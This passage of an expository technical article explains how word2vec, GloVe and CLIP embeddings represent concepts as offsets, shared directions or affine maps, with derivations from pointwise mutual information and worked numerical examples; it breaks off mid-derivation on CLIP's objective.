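# Offsets, directions and rotations: how neural networks represent concepts, and what analogy arithmetic shows

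## Embeddings, the parallelogram rule, and four meanings of "linear"

A neural network turns each word, text or image it processes into a list of numbers called an embedding. Researchers treat an embedding as a vector, which is a point in a space with one dimension for each number, or equally an arrow from the origin to that point. Embeddings commonly have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Training sets the numbers, and nobody assigns a meaning to any one of them. Still, inputs with similar meanings tend to end up close together, and the differences between embeddings often follow regular patterns. In the best-known case, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a point close to the vector for "queen". Such patterns are the main evidence of how a network represents a concept such as gender, plural number or the colour red.

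The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

Here x · y is the inner product, found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results, and ‖x‖ is the length of x. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. It ignores length, so (2, 1) and (4, 2) have a cosine similarity of 1 although the second is twice as long as the first.

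Many of the embeddings in this field come from word2vec, GloVe and CLIP. Word2vec trains word vectors to predict which words occur near one another in text. GloVe fits word vectors so that the inner product of two vectors, plus a correction for each word, matches the logarithm of how often the two words occur together. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) describes these encoders as sharing one space, where training aligns each image with its caption. Word2vec and GloVe give a word the same vector wherever it occurs, whereas CLIP computes a vector for a whole image or caption, so the phrase "red car" has its own embedding.

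### The parallelogram rule

The use of vector differences to represent relations comes from psychology and is older than any of these models. In *A Model for Analogical Reasoning*, Rumelhart and Abrahamson (1973) proposed it as an account of how people solve analogies. Their vectors came from a study in which Nancy Henley asked people to rate how dissimilar each pair of 30 common mammals was, from 0 to 10. She then used multidimensional scaling, which places items so that the distances between them match such ratings, and three dimensions gave a reasonable fit. For a question of the form "a is to b as c is to ?", Rumelhart and Abrahamson placed the ideal answer at c + b − a and predicted that people would favour the option nearest to it. The rule is named after the parallelogram whose corners are a, b, c and the ideal answer.

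They tested the prediction on 35 students, who each ranked four possible answers to each of 30 problems, such as "rat is to pig as goat is to ?" with the options chimpanzee, cow, rabbit and sheep. Students ranked the option nearest to the ideal point first 70.9% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

Forty years later Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, found the same geometry in vectors that no human had rated. They took the word vectors from a recurrent neural network, a model that reads text one word at a time, which they had trained to predict the next word in 320 million words of broadcast news. They assumed that all pairs of words in a given relation differ by "the same constant offset", and answered "a is to b as c is to ?" in two steps. After scaling every word vector to length 1, they computed

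y = x_b − x_a + x_c

and then chose the word whose vector had the highest cosine similarity to y. With a = man, b = king and c = woman, y falls very close to "queen".

The king and queen example illustrated the method, but the main test was about grammar. It had 8,000 questions such as "see is to saw as return is to ?", and accuracy was 39.6% with the largest vectors. Vectors from latent semantic analysis, an older technique based on word counts, scored at most 16.5% when trained on the same text, and guessing would score a small fraction of a percent. The method was also used to rank word pairs by how well they fit a relation of meaning, such as that between clothing and a shirt. Its rankings had an average correlation of 0.275 with the reference ranking, compared with 0.230 for the best earlier system, though a correlation of 0.275 still leaves most of the ranking unexplained.

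The 2013 procedure is also less strict than the hypothesis behind it. A constant offset requires two differences to agree in direction and length, while the procedure only requires y to be closer in direction to the right word than to any other candidate. Later critics found other weaknesses in the test, including that it excludes the three question words from the possible answers.

In *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy*, Chen, Peterson and Griffiths (2017) tested whether the length of difference vectors matters. They collected human ratings of how similar the relations in two word pairs were, then compared these ratings with two measures computed from word2vec and GloVe vectors. One was the cosine between the two difference vectors, which ignores length, and the other was the distance between them, which takes length into account. Neither measure predicted the ratings well for all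 ten types of relation. Cosine did best on relations such as farmer and tractor, but failed completely on contrasts such as old and young. Distance improved the predictions for contrasts and did very well on relations of place and time.

The evidence for the rule as a theory of human thought is mixed. Peterson, Chen and Griffiths reported in 2020 that simpler heuristics, such as picking a word similar to c, predicted the full range of people's answers better than the parallelogram did. Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, gave the same 846 problems to six language models and asked people to rate both human and machine answers. People rated the answers of five of the six models slightly higher than human ones, and the better-rated answers lay closer to the parallelogram point. The rule may therefore be a better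 description of the analogies people find good than of the ones they produce. The study measured parallelograms in GloVe's space, so we can't infer from this result how the six language models arrange concepts internally.

### Translation, rotation, scaling and affine maps

Adding an offset is one of several simple ways to move a point. A translation adds a fixed vector. Adding (3, 0), for example, moves the point (2, 1) to (5, 1). A rotation turns points about the origin and keeps all lengths and angles. A quarter turn anticlockwise moves (2, 1) to (−1, 2). Scaling by 2 moves (2, 1) to (4, 2). An affine map multiplies the point by a matrix and then adds a fixed vector. If the matrix gives the quarter turn and the vector is (3, 0), the point (2, 1) moves first to (−1, 2) and then to (2, 2). Translations, rotations and scalings are all affine maps.

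Applying the same maps to a second point, (0, 1), shows how they differ. The translation moves it by (3, 0), just as it moved the first point. The quarter turn moves (2, 1) by (−3, 1) but moves (0, 1) by (−1, −1), which is a different distance in a different direction. Scaling by 2 moves each point by its own coordinates, so (2, 1) moves by (2, 1) and (0, 1) moves by (0, 1). If a network represented the change from "man" to "woman" by a rotation, no single offset could describe that change for all words.

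In strict mathematical usage, a linear map leaves the origin fixed. Rotations and scalings are linear in this sense, but translations are not. In this literature, however, "linear" very often refers to adding an offset, which is a translation.

### Four claims under one name

Much of the recent debate concerns the "linear representation hypothesis". Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted two new papers using the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025, and found that the papers did not agree on its definition. Some claim that a concept can be read from the embedding by a simple formula, some that all changes in the concept lie along one line, and some that adding a vector changes the concept.

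Stating the claims exactly takes a little notation. Let z describe an input by listing the value of every concept in it, for instance "square, red", and let f(z) be its embedding. Let z′ be the same description with one concept changed from "off" to "on", or from one value to another. The two inputs form a counterfactual pair, and the values that stay the same are the context. Four different claims then go by the name "linear":

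- Linear readability: there are weights w and a threshold t such that w · f(z) > t exactly when the concept is on. A linear probe is a pair of w and t that someone has fitted to examples.
- Shared direction: there is a vector v such that f(z′) − f(z) = αv for every counterfactual pair, where the number α may differ from context to context.
- Constant offset: there is a vector v such that f(z′) − f(z) = v for every counterfactual pair.
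- One affine map: there are a matrix A and a vector b such that f(z′) = A f(z) + b for every counterfactual pair.

*Do vision models know that three is three?* (Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh, 2026) defines versions of readability, shared direction and constant offset. Its definition of shared direction allows α to be any real number, while other definitions require α to be positive. If α can be negative, turning a concept on could move the embedding forwards in one context and backwards in another. The affine claim appears in studies of factual relations, where researchers look for one matrix and one vector that map each country's representation to its capital's.

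A constant offset is a shared direction with α always equal to 1. It is also a single affine map where A is the identity and b equals v. The converses are false. A concept that moves the embedding by v in one context and by 3v in another has a shared direction but no constant offset. A rotation is an affine map, but it has no shared direction because it moves different vectors in different directions.

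A shared direction does not guarantee an affine map either. Suppose that embeddings are single numbers and that a concept takes 0 to 10, 1 to 11 and 2 to 13. All three moves go the same way along the line, but an affine map that takes 0 to 10 and 1 to 11 must take 2 to 12. Such a conflict can appear only when there are enough pairs. In a space of several hundred dimensions, some affine map fits almost any few hundred pairs perfectly, so the claim that a concept acts as an affine map is meaningful only if the map also works on pairs that weren't used to fit it.

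A constant offset does not guarantee readability. Suppose again that embeddings are single numbers, and that a concept moves the embedding from 0 to 1 in one context and from 1.5 to 2.5 in another. The offset is 1 both times, but no threshold separates the "off" points, 0 and 1.5, from the "on" points, 1 and 2.5. A constant offset is a special case of both a shared direction and an affine map, so neither of those guarantees readability either.

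The problem arises because the context moves the embedding along the same line as the concept. Adding a second dimension that records the context solves the problem. If the pairs are (0, 0) to (1, 0) and (1.5, 1) to (2.5, 1), then the first coordinate minus 1.5 times the second equals 0 for both "off" points and 1 for both "on" points. In general, a constant offset v is readable when adding v raises some weighted sum of the coordinates by more than that sum varies among the "off" embeddings. Such a sum usually exists when embeddings have many dimensions, which may be why readability and constant offsets often occur together.

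Another remedy is to let the threshold move. In the one-dimensional example a threshold of 0.5 works in one context and a threshold of 2 in the other. Experiments on whether a probe transfers between contexts often allow for this by first subtracting the average embedding of each context. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, calculated how well such transfer should work. They considered a probe that learns to tell squares from circles on red shapes and then faces blue ones, after centring. If c is the cosine similarity between the square-minus-circle difference for red shapes and the same difference for blue shapes, the expected error is roughly

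Φ(−c ‖u‖ / 2σ)

where u is the difference for blue shapes, σ is the spread of the blue embeddings along the probe, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The error falls as c rises. A shared direction therefore supports a probe that works everywhere up to a shift of threshold, even where a single fixed threshold fails.

A linear probe can also read a concept that has no shared direction. Suppose a concept moves (0, 0) to (1, 0) in one context and (0, 5) to (1, 9) in another. A threshold of 0.5 on the first coordinate classifies all four points correctly, but the differences (1, 0) and (1, 4) have a cosine similarity of only about 0.24. Uselis and colleagues proved that stronger requirements rule out such cases. For concepts with two values each, they required probes trained on only some combinations of concepts to classify all the rest, and to give the same probabilities whichever permitted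 set of combinations they were trained on. Embeddings that meet these requirements must be sums of one vector per concept, so each concept has a constant offset.

Ordinary probing experiments test for much less. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) applied probes to networks with random weights to show how little a successful probe establishes. In a simulation with two hidden variables, a probe recovered both almost perfectly from a random network about 100 units wide. They also tested DINOv3, a vision model, on cartoon scenes in which they had set the position of every figure. A probe on the trained model explained 88% of the variation in the positions, and a well-tuned probe on an untrained copy still explained 66%. Predicting the embeddings from the positions separated the two networks far more clearly, with the positions explaining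 18% of the variation in the trained model's embeddings and 2% in the untrained copy's. A good probe score is therefore compatible with very different geometries, although the 18% figure does not rule out a constant offset for position, because an embedding also has to represent everything else in the scene. A linear probe can also fail on concepts that are represented linearly, if the network packs more concepts into an embedding than the embedding has dimensions.

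All of the definitions require exact agreement in every context, which is rare in real networks, so researchers measure the degree of agreement instead. For a shared direction, the natural measure is the cosine similarity between the differences that a concept produces in two contexts. A value of 1 corresponds to the strict definition with positive α. Yang and colleagues tracked this value while an image network learned to classify coloured shapes, and it levelled off well below 1. Agreement also depends on which contexts are compared. Sonthalia and colleagues studied how 46 vision models represent the change from two to three, using pictures of dots, fingers, handwritten digits and spheres. Within each kind of picture, the direction of this change was more consistent than chance in every model. But a direction estimated from one kind of picture fitted another kind better than chance in only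 46.9% of cases.

Most researchers accept that networks make many concepts linearly readable, but they disagree about how the embedding moves when a concept changes. On the offset view, the change adds the same vector in every context. On the shared-direction view, it moves the embedding along the same line in every context, by a distance that depends on the context. On the third view, it applies a linear transformation, such as a rotation or scaling, within a subspace (a line, plane or higher-dimensional flat set through the origin), so both the distance and the direction of the move depend on where the embedding starts.

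## The case for offsets: why word vectors trained on co-occurrence form parallelograms

Word2vec and GloVe learn only from which words occur near one another, yet offsets such as queen − king and woman − man come out similar. The strongest argument for the constant-offset claim is a proof that such offsets follow from regularities in the text. If replacing "king" with "queen" changes each nearby word's frequency by the same factor as replacing "man" with "woman" does, then the two offsets are equal. The proof needs assumptions that real text and training meet only roughly, and most of the theoretical work since 2015 has tried to explain why the parallelograms appear anyway.

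### Pointwise mutual information

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance. Let p(w, c) be the probability that a pair of neighbouring words, drawn at random from the text, consists of the word w and the context word c. Let p(c | w) be the probability that a word near w is c. Then

PMI(w, c) = log [ p(w, c) / (p(w) p(c)) ] = log [ p(c | w) / p(c) ]

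If "crown" makes up 0.1% of all words but 0.4% of the words near "king", the PMI of the two words is log 4, or about 1.39 with natural logarithms. PMI is 0 when two words occur together as often as chance predicts, and negative when they occur together less often than that.

The usual version of word2vec learns two vectors for each word. One is the word vector x_w, which represents the word at the centre of a window of text. The other is the context vector u_c, which represents the word as a neighbour of some other word. In 2014 Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg proved that, if the vectors have enough dimensions, the training objective is at its best when

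x_w · u_c = PMI(w, c) − log k

for every w and c. Here k is the number of randomly chosen words that training contrasts with each real neighbour. Allen and Hospedales (2019), in *Analogies Explained*, conjecture that the argument below also explains GloVe's offsets, though perhaps more weakly because GloVe's correction for each word gives it extra freedom.

### From equal ratios to equal offsets

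Subtracting the equation for "king" from the equation for "queen" removes both log k and p(c):

(x_queen − x_king) · u_c = log [ p(c | queen) / p(c | king) ]

The same subtraction for the other pair gives

(x_woman − x_man) · u_c = log [ p(c | woman) / p(c | man) ]

Now suppose that the two ratios are equal for every context word c:

p(c | queen) / p(c | king) = p(c | woman) / p(c | man)

The two offsets then have the same inner product with every context vector, so their difference is at right angles to every context vector. If the context vectors span the space, meaning that every vector in it is a weighted sum of them, only the zero vector is at right angles to them all. The difference is then zero, so x_queen − x_king = x_woman − x_man.

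Suppose "she" makes up 4% of the words near "queen" and 1% of those near "king", and 8% of the words near "woman" and 2% of those near "man". Both ratios are 4, so both offsets have an inner product of log 4 ≈ 1.39 with the context vector of "she", even though "she" is twice as common near "woman" as near "queen".

One context word is not enough to determine an offset. If the embeddings have two dimensions and the context vector of "she" is (1, 0), the first coordinate of each offset must be 1.39, but the second could be anything. Suppose "crown" has the context vector (1, 1) and is as common near "king" as near "queen", and as common near "man" as near "woman". Its log ratios are then 0, so the two coordinates of each offset must add up to 0, and both offsets must be (1.39, −1.39).

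Jeffrey Pennington, Richard Socher and Christopher Manning, who created GloVe, suggested in 2014 that analogies depend on such ratios. In *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (2018), Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst proved that, for word2vec vectors that reproduce PMI exactly, offsets are equal if and only if the ratios are equal.

The condition rules out any interaction between gender and royalty. Changing a word from male to female may multiply the chance of "she" by 4 and the chance of "beard" by 0.1, but each multiplier has to be the same for royal and ordinary people. If the log ratios for one pair are instead a fixed multiple of those for the other, the same steps give parallel offsets of different lengths. For example, if the log ratios for one pair were twice those for the other for every context word, as with ratios of 16 and 4, one offset would be twice as long as the other.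 Gender would then have a shared direction but no constant offset.

### Rival derivations and their assumptions

A vocabulary of 10,000 words has a PMI table with 100 million entries, and vectors of a few hundred dimensions can't reproduce it exactly. Arora, Li and colleagues (2015), in *RAND-WALK*, tried to explain why they come close. In their model a "discourse vector", which stands for the current topic, drifts slowly and at random over a sphere. At each step the model emits a word w with probability proportional to exp(discourse · x_w). They assumed that word vectors point evenly in all directions, a property called isotropy. Averaging over every position of the discourse vector then gives

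log p(w) ≈ ‖x_w‖² / 2d − log Z

log p(w, w′) ≈ ‖x_w + x_w′‖² / 2d − 2 log Z

where d is the number of dimensions and Z is a constant. Subtracting log p(w) and log p(w′) from log p(w, w′) cancels Z and the squared lengths, and leaves PMI(w, w′) ≈ x_w · x_w′ / d.

The error in this approximation can be as large as the PMI value itself. It can also exceed the gap between the right answer to an analogy and the runner-up, so the approximation alone does not explain why analogies work. Arora and colleagues argued that giving the vectors few dimensions solves this problem. An offset has only a few hundred coordinates, but it must fit one noisy equation for each of thousands of context words, so errors in individual equations tend to cancel.

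The evidence for isotropy is mixed. Arora and colleagues found it in their own word vectors, but Ethayarajh and colleagues cite experiments in which David Mimno and Laure Thompson (2017) generally did not find it in word2vec vectors. The model also gives each word a single vector for both roles. Allen and Hospedales object that a PMI table built from one set of vectors would have to be positive semidefinite, with no negative eigenvalues, but the tables for typical corpora have some.

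In 2017, Alex Gittens, Dimitris Achlioptas and Michael Mahoney gave a different explanation, based on paraphrase. A word paraphrases a set of words if it has the same distribution of neighbours as the set has when its members appear together. "King", for instance, might paraphrase "man" and "royal". They showed that the vector of the paraphrase is the sum of the vectors in the set, but only if all words are equally frequent. This condition fails in real text, where a few words are far more common than the rest.

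Allen and Hospedales dropped the assumption of equal frequency and kept track of the errors instead. They compared the pair {queen, man} with the pair {king, woman} and obtained an exact equation:

PMI(queen, c) = PMI(king, c) − PMI(man, c) + PMI(woman, c) + ρ(c) + σ(c) − τ

The paraphrase error, ρ(c) = log [ p(c | queen, man) / p(c | king, woman) ], compares how likely the word c is to appear near both "queen" and "man" with how likely it is to appear near both "king" and "woman". The other two error terms compare how strongly the words within each pair depend on each other, σ(c) near c and τ in the text as a whole. If the errors are small or cancel, the four words' rows in the PMI table form a parallelogram, and a roughly linear compression into fewer dimensions preserves it.

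Rearranging the equation shows that the total error, ρ(c) + σ(c) − τ, equals the logarithm of the queen-to-king ratio minus the logarithm of the woman-to-man ratio. The equation therefore splits any failure of the ratio condition into parts. It is an identity that holds for any four words, so its value as an explanation depends on whether ρ is small when analogies succeed.

In *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies*, Fournier and Dunbar (2021) checked this on 100 million characters of Wikipedia. Only 16% of the word pairs that the theory needs, such as "king" and "woman", occurred together within a window of five words. For the rest, ρ was undefined. For the pairs that did occur together, they ranked the analogy's pair against all 100 million possible pairs of common words by how good a paraphrase each was. Its average rank was between about 727,000th and 52 millionth, depending on the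 relation.

Allen and Hospedales assumed a corpus and window large enough to contain every pair, and more text would give better estimates. But word2vec, trained on the same text with the same window, still solved analogies about as well as usual, so small paraphrase errors are unlikely to be the reason.

Ethayarajh and colleagues looked for a condition that involves only the four words in the analogy and not every context word. They defined a shifted PMI,

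csPMI(w, w′) = PMI(w, w′) + log p(w, w′)

and related it to distance. Their proof assumes that the vectors reproduce PMI exactly, that each context vector is the same multiple λ of its word vector, and that all the words in the analogy are equally likely to recur near themselves. It follows that

λ ‖x_w − x_w′‖² = α − csPMI(w, w′)

for some constant α, so words with a high csPMI lie close together. Opposite sides of a parallelogram have equal lengths. If king, queen, man and woman form one, then csPMI(king, queen) must equal csPMI(man, woman), csPMI(king, man) must equal csPMI(queen, woman), and the four points must lie in a plane.

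The theorem presents these conditions as both necessary and sufficient, but a crossed quadrilateral also meets them. With man at (0, 0), woman at (1, 1), king at (2, 1) and queen at (3, 0), the man–woman and king–queen distances are both √2, and the man–king and woman–queen distances are both √5. But the gender offsets are (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles. The ratio condition rules out this case because it fixes the whole offset, not just its length. Allen and Hospedales's objection to using a single vector for each word also applies to the assumption that context vectors are multiples of word vectors.

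The csPMI condition has some empirical support. Across 14 relations, analogies succeeded more often when csPMI varied less among the word pairs, with a correlation of −0.70. The variance was 0.35 for well-known capitals and their countries and 4.0 for countries and their currencies, where analogies mostly failed. But a country and its currency typically occurred together only 19 times in the corpus, compared with more than 3,400 for a well-known capital and its country. Word2vec fits rare pairs less accurately, so part of the correlation may reflect sparse data.

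### Parallel lines from a contrastive loss

Parallel offsets do not require PMI or logarithms. Ri, Lee and Verma (2023), in *Contrastive Loss is All You Need to Recover Analogies as Parallel Lines*, trained word vectors with a loss that only pulls together words that occur near each other and pushes apart words that don't. At the optimum, each word's vector is

x_w = r_w ( Σ_c p(c | w) x̂_c − m )

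where x̂_c is the vector of c scaled to length 1, m is the average of all the scaled vectors, and r_w is a scaling factor. In other words, each vector points from the overall average towards the weighted average of the word's neighbours.

For words with the same scaling factor r, the offset from "king" to "queen" is r times the sum of [p(c | queen) − p(c | king)] x̂_c over all context words c. If each probability difference is ζ times the corresponding one for "man" and "woman", with the same ζ for every context word, then the offset from "king" to "queen" is ζ times the offset from "man" to "woman". The four words form a parallelogram when ζ = 1 and otherwise a trapezoid with only one pair of parallel sides.

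This condition requires equal differences, while the PMI condition requires equal ratios, so the same text can satisfy one and not the other. In the earlier example, the difference for "she" is 0.03 for the royal pair and 0.06 for the ordinary pair. Suppose that every gendered context word is likewise half as common near "king" and "queen" as near "man" and "woman", and that neutral words make up the remainder. The ratios then match exactly, so vectors that reproduce PMI have a constant gender offset, but the contrastive loss makes the royal offset half as long as the ordinary one. The training objective, as well as the text, can therefore determine whether a concept has a constant offset or only a shared direction.

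Ri and colleagues measured how often the condition holds on Wikipedia. For each analogy, they compared the two pairs' lists of probability differences. The lists were more nearly parallel for true analogies than for random or shuffled sets of four words. They examined 984 analogies with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 (ignoring sign), and ζ was within 5% of 1 in only 210 of them. By this measure, parallel lines describe these analogies much better than parallelograms do.

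The measure gives most weight to very common context words because it uses raw probabilities. That may be why "fall is to rise as under is to over" scored 1.000, while "monkey is to infant as fox is to cub", an ordinary analogy between animals and their young, scored 0.0001.

### Words as lists of attributes

In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) proposed an explanation for why the ratio condition holds. They treat a word as a list of attributes with two values each, such as royal or not royal and female or male. Every combination is a word, so d attributes give 2^d words. Each attribute affects which words a word co-occurs with, independently of the other attributes.

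Let M(i, j) = P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j)), the ratio whose logarithm is the PMI. In the simplest version of the model, where both values of every attribute are equally common, M(i, j) is a product with one factor for each attribute. The factor is 1 + s if the two words share the attribute's value and 1 − s if they don't, where s is the attribute's strength, between 0 and 1.

If the two attributes are royalty, with strength 0.5, and gender, with strength 0.2, then M(king, queen) = 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 and M(man, queen) = 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Changing the first word's gender replaces the factor 0.8 with 1.2 whether or not the word is royal, so the ratio condition holds exactly.

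Korchinski and colleagues then built embeddings from the eigenvectors of M. An eigenvector is here a list with one number for each word, which multiplication by M stretches or shrinks without otherwise changing, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which it stretches. The set of all the eigenvalues is the spectrum. The best K-dimensional approximation of M uses the K eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. Each one supplies one coordinate for every word, after multiplication by the square root of its eigenvalue. The two-attribute example has four eigenvectors:

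| Eigenvector | Eigenvalue | man | woman | king | queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Royalty | 2 | −0.71 | −0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Gender | 0.8 | −0.45 | 0.45 | −0.45 | 0.45 |
| Royalty × gender | 0.4 | 0.32 | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0.32 |

With two dimensions, "man" and "woman" have the same embedding, and so do "king" and "queen". The third dimension separates them and produces a parallelogram, because the gender offset is (0, 0, 0.89) for both pairs. With the fourth dimension, the four points no longer form a parallelogram. The offset from "man" to "woman" becomes (0, 0, 0.89, −0.63), the offset from "king" to "queen" becomes (0, 0, 0.89, 0.63), and their cosine similarity falls from 1 to 1/3. The point king − man + woman is now closer to "king" (1.10 away) than to "queen" (1.26 away).

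With more attributes, too, analogies become more accurate as the first dimensions each add an attribute, and they can become less accurate when later dimensions add products of attributes. If all attributes have similar strengths, every single attribute has a larger eigenvalue than any product, so some number of dimensions includes all the attributes and none of the products. If the strengths vary widely, some products have larger eigenvalues than some single attributes, and typically no number of dimensions gives perfect analogies. For instance, attributes with strengths 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 have eigenvalues proportional to those strengths, and the product of the two strongest has an eigenvalue proportional to 0.72, much larger than the weakest attribute's.

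Taking logarithms removes the problem by turning products into sums. Log M, which is the PMI table, has one term for each attribute. It has at most d + 1 nonzero eigenvalues, however much the strengths vary, and each attribute has a constant offset. In simulations with eight attributes, embeddings built from log M solved every analogy once they had eight dimensions. On Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, log M gave better analogies than M, and its accuracy levelled off as dimensions were added. The model thus gives a reason why methods based on PMI work better than methods based on raw co-occurrence.

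Random errors in log M bring the decline back. They create many additional eigenvectors with small eigenvalues, which collectively outweigh the attributes once the embedding has roughly 2^(d/2)/σ dimensions, where σ is the size of the errors. With fewer dimensions, the model is robust. Korchinski and colleagues simulated 12 attributes, which give 4,096 possible words. Even when they kept only 15% of the words and added noise, analogies worked very well from about 12 dimensions upwards.

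The model also explains an odd finding from 2020. Hsiao-Yu Chiang, Jose Camacho-Collados and Zachary Pardos removed from a corpus the passages in which the paired words of a relation, such as "king" and "queen", occur together, and the analogies still worked. In the model with eight attributes, removing the direct co-occurrences for one attribute changes 256 of the 65,536 entries in the table. This change has a size of about 16, while the eigenvalues are on the order of 256, so the leading eigenvectors barely change. The network learns the gender offset from how each word occurs with all the other words, even if the two words in a pair never occur together.

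Korchinski and colleagues also criticised Arora and colleagues' assumption that word vectors are isotropic. Isotropic vectors would make the d leading eigenvalues of the PMI table equal, but the actual eigenvalues vary widely.

Word2vec does not calculate eigenvectors, so it is a further question whether its training has the same effect. *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* gives an exact solution for a simplified word2vec loss that behaves very similarly in experiments. The simplified model learns one linear subspace at a time, each at right angles to the others, and the corpus statistics and training settings determine the result. The relevant table is a normalised version of co-occurrence whose entries are

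x = 2(M − 1) / (M + 1)

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) shows that PMI equals x + x³/12 plus smaller terms, so PMI and x are nearly equal for moderate values. At M = 1.5, for example, x is 0.400 and PMI is 0.405. For words that never occur together, PMI is minus infinity but x is only −2. The paper partly closes the gap between Levy and Goldberg's result, which requires enough dimensions to reproduce the whole PMI table, and practice, where people use a few hundred.

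### Where the assumptions fail in real text

The spanning assumption is the easiest to satisfy, because there are thousands of context vectors and only a few hundred dimensions. The assumption that inner products equal PMI holds only roughly. Fournier and Dunbar trained word2vec with settings chosen to match the theory as closely as possible, then compared each word's vector with the one the PMI table predicts. The correlation averaged 0.64 over the 10,000 most common words and was 0.83 for "king", one of the highest values.

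Later processing can distort even an exact parallelogram. Many researchers, including Mikolov and colleagues, scale every word vector to length 1 before they do the arithmetic. Suppose that man is (1, 0), woman is (1, 1), king is (3, 0) and queen is (3, 1), so that the gender offset is (0, 1) for both pairs. After scaling, the two offsets still point in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.97, but one is more than twice as long as the other.

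The ratio condition is the most demanding assumption, since it has to hold for every context word. Words with several meanings easily violate it. "Queen" occurs near "bee" far more often than "king" does, but "woman" and "man" don't differ in this way. Since all of a word's senses share one vector, contexts from irrelevant senses affect the offset. Ethayarajh and colleagues give the example "open is to closed as high is to low", which makes sense to people but is unlikely to form a parallelogram because all four words have many meanings.

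Attributes may also fail to be independent. Some apply only within a category, as breed does to dogs, and Korchinski and colleagues list such hierarchies among the limits of their model. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) replaces independent attributes with a tree of concepts, in which co-occurrence depends on the distance between two words. In WordNet, a database that arranges word meanings in such a tree, average co-occurrence falls quickly with distance. Korchinski and colleagues' proof of exact parallelograms does not apply to the tree model, because it assumes that attributes combine freely.

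Given these failures, we would expect offsets in real embeddings to agree only partly, and they do. A 2020 study cited by Fournier and Dunbar found that offsets for the same relation were more parallel than those for unmatched words, but still closer to perpendicular than to parallel.

The derivation therefore supports the constant-offset claim only to the extent that a relation changes the probabilities of context words by the same factors in every pair. Grammatical number and gender plausibly come close, because "they" or "she" tends to become more common whichever noun is made plural or feminine. The relation between animals and their young does not, because "infant" appears near words about hospitals and families more often than "cub" does. The derivation gives no reason to expect a constant offset for such a relation, even if people find the analogy obvious and a linear probe could tell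 the young animals from the adults.

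## The case for offsets in vision-language models: composite concepts as sums

The derivations for word2vec and GloVe concern single words. CLIP's text encoder processes all the words of a caption together, so "red" could contribute differently to "red car" and "red house", and the embedding of a phrase need not be a sum of parts. But in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023) found that sums approximate CLIP's caption embeddings well enough to replace them in several tasks. They also worked out when the sums are exact.

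### Additive decompositions and ideal words

Suppose that captions vary in k factors, such as colour and object, and let f(z) be the embedding of the caption with the values z = (z₁, …, z_k). The embeddings have an additive decomposition if every value of every factor has a vector u such that

f(z) = u(z₁) + … + u(z_k)

for every combination of values. With two factors, f(red, car) = u(red) + u(car). Subtracting f(blue, car) cancels u(car) and leaves u(red) − u(blue), whatever the object is, so each change of colour has a constant offset. The converse also holds. An additive decomposition is therefore the constant-offset claim for all the factors at once.

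These vectors are not unique. Adding (5, 5) to every colour vector and subtracting it from every object vector leaves all the sums unchanged, so u(red) has no meaning by itself. Trager and colleagues removed this freedom by separating out a common vector u₀:

f(z) = u₀ + u(z₁) + … + u(z_k)

They required the vectors for each factor's values to sum to zero, which only one set of vectors does. They called these vectors "ideal words". An ideal word describes a value relative to its alternatives. If red and blue are the only colours, their ideal words are exact opposites, and including a third colour usually changes both.

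The ideal words are easy to compute, because they are averages. Here are invented two-dimensional embeddings for two colours and three objects:

| | car | bike | house |
|---|---|---|---|
| green | (6, 4) | (3, 5) | (3, 3) |
| red | (4, 2) | (1, 3) | (1, 1) |

The average of all six embeddings is u₀ = (3, 3). The three green captions average (4, 4), so the ideal word for "green" is (4, 4) − (3, 3) = (1, 1), and the one for "red" is (−1, −1). In the same way, the ideal words for "car", "bike" and "house" are (2, 0), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The sum for "green car" is (3, 3) + (1, 1) + (2, 0) = (6, 4), which equals its embedding, and the other five sums also match exactly.

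If the embeddings do not decompose exactly, the same averages give the additive approximation with the smallest total squared error. For example, "green house" can suggest a building for growing plants. Suppose this meaning moves its embedding from (3, 3) to (3, 9). Then u₀ becomes (3, 4), "green" becomes (1, 2) and "house" becomes (−1, 1), so the approximation for "green house" is (3, 7). The other approximations also change, including "green car", which is now (6, 5) when it should be (6, 4).

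A single unusual phrase matters less in a larger grid. If all the other captions decompose exactly, the approximation keeps two thirds of the peculiarity of "green house" in this grid, but would keep 40% in a grid of five colours and four objects and about 1% in a grid of 115 adjectives and 245 nouns. Weighted averages can further reduce the influence of a known idiom.

Trager, Achille and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Structures in Neural Embeddings and Interaction Decompositions*, studied the part of an embedding that the sum leaves out, which they called the interaction. For the four words of the best-known analogy, the interaction in the vector for "woman" is

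(woman − man − queen + king) / 4

This is zero exactly when the four words form a parallelogram.

Exact additivity greatly restricts the embeddings. A grid of 115 adjectives and 245 nouns has 28,175 captions, but if their embeddings are additive, they span at most 1 + 114 + 244 = 359 dimensions. Randomly chosen vectors would almost never be additive.

### Sums and conditional independence

CLIP's training objective treats the inner product of a caption's embedding and an image's embedding as the logarithm of a probability. If v_y is the embedding of the image y, then

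log p(z, y) = f(z) · v_y + constant

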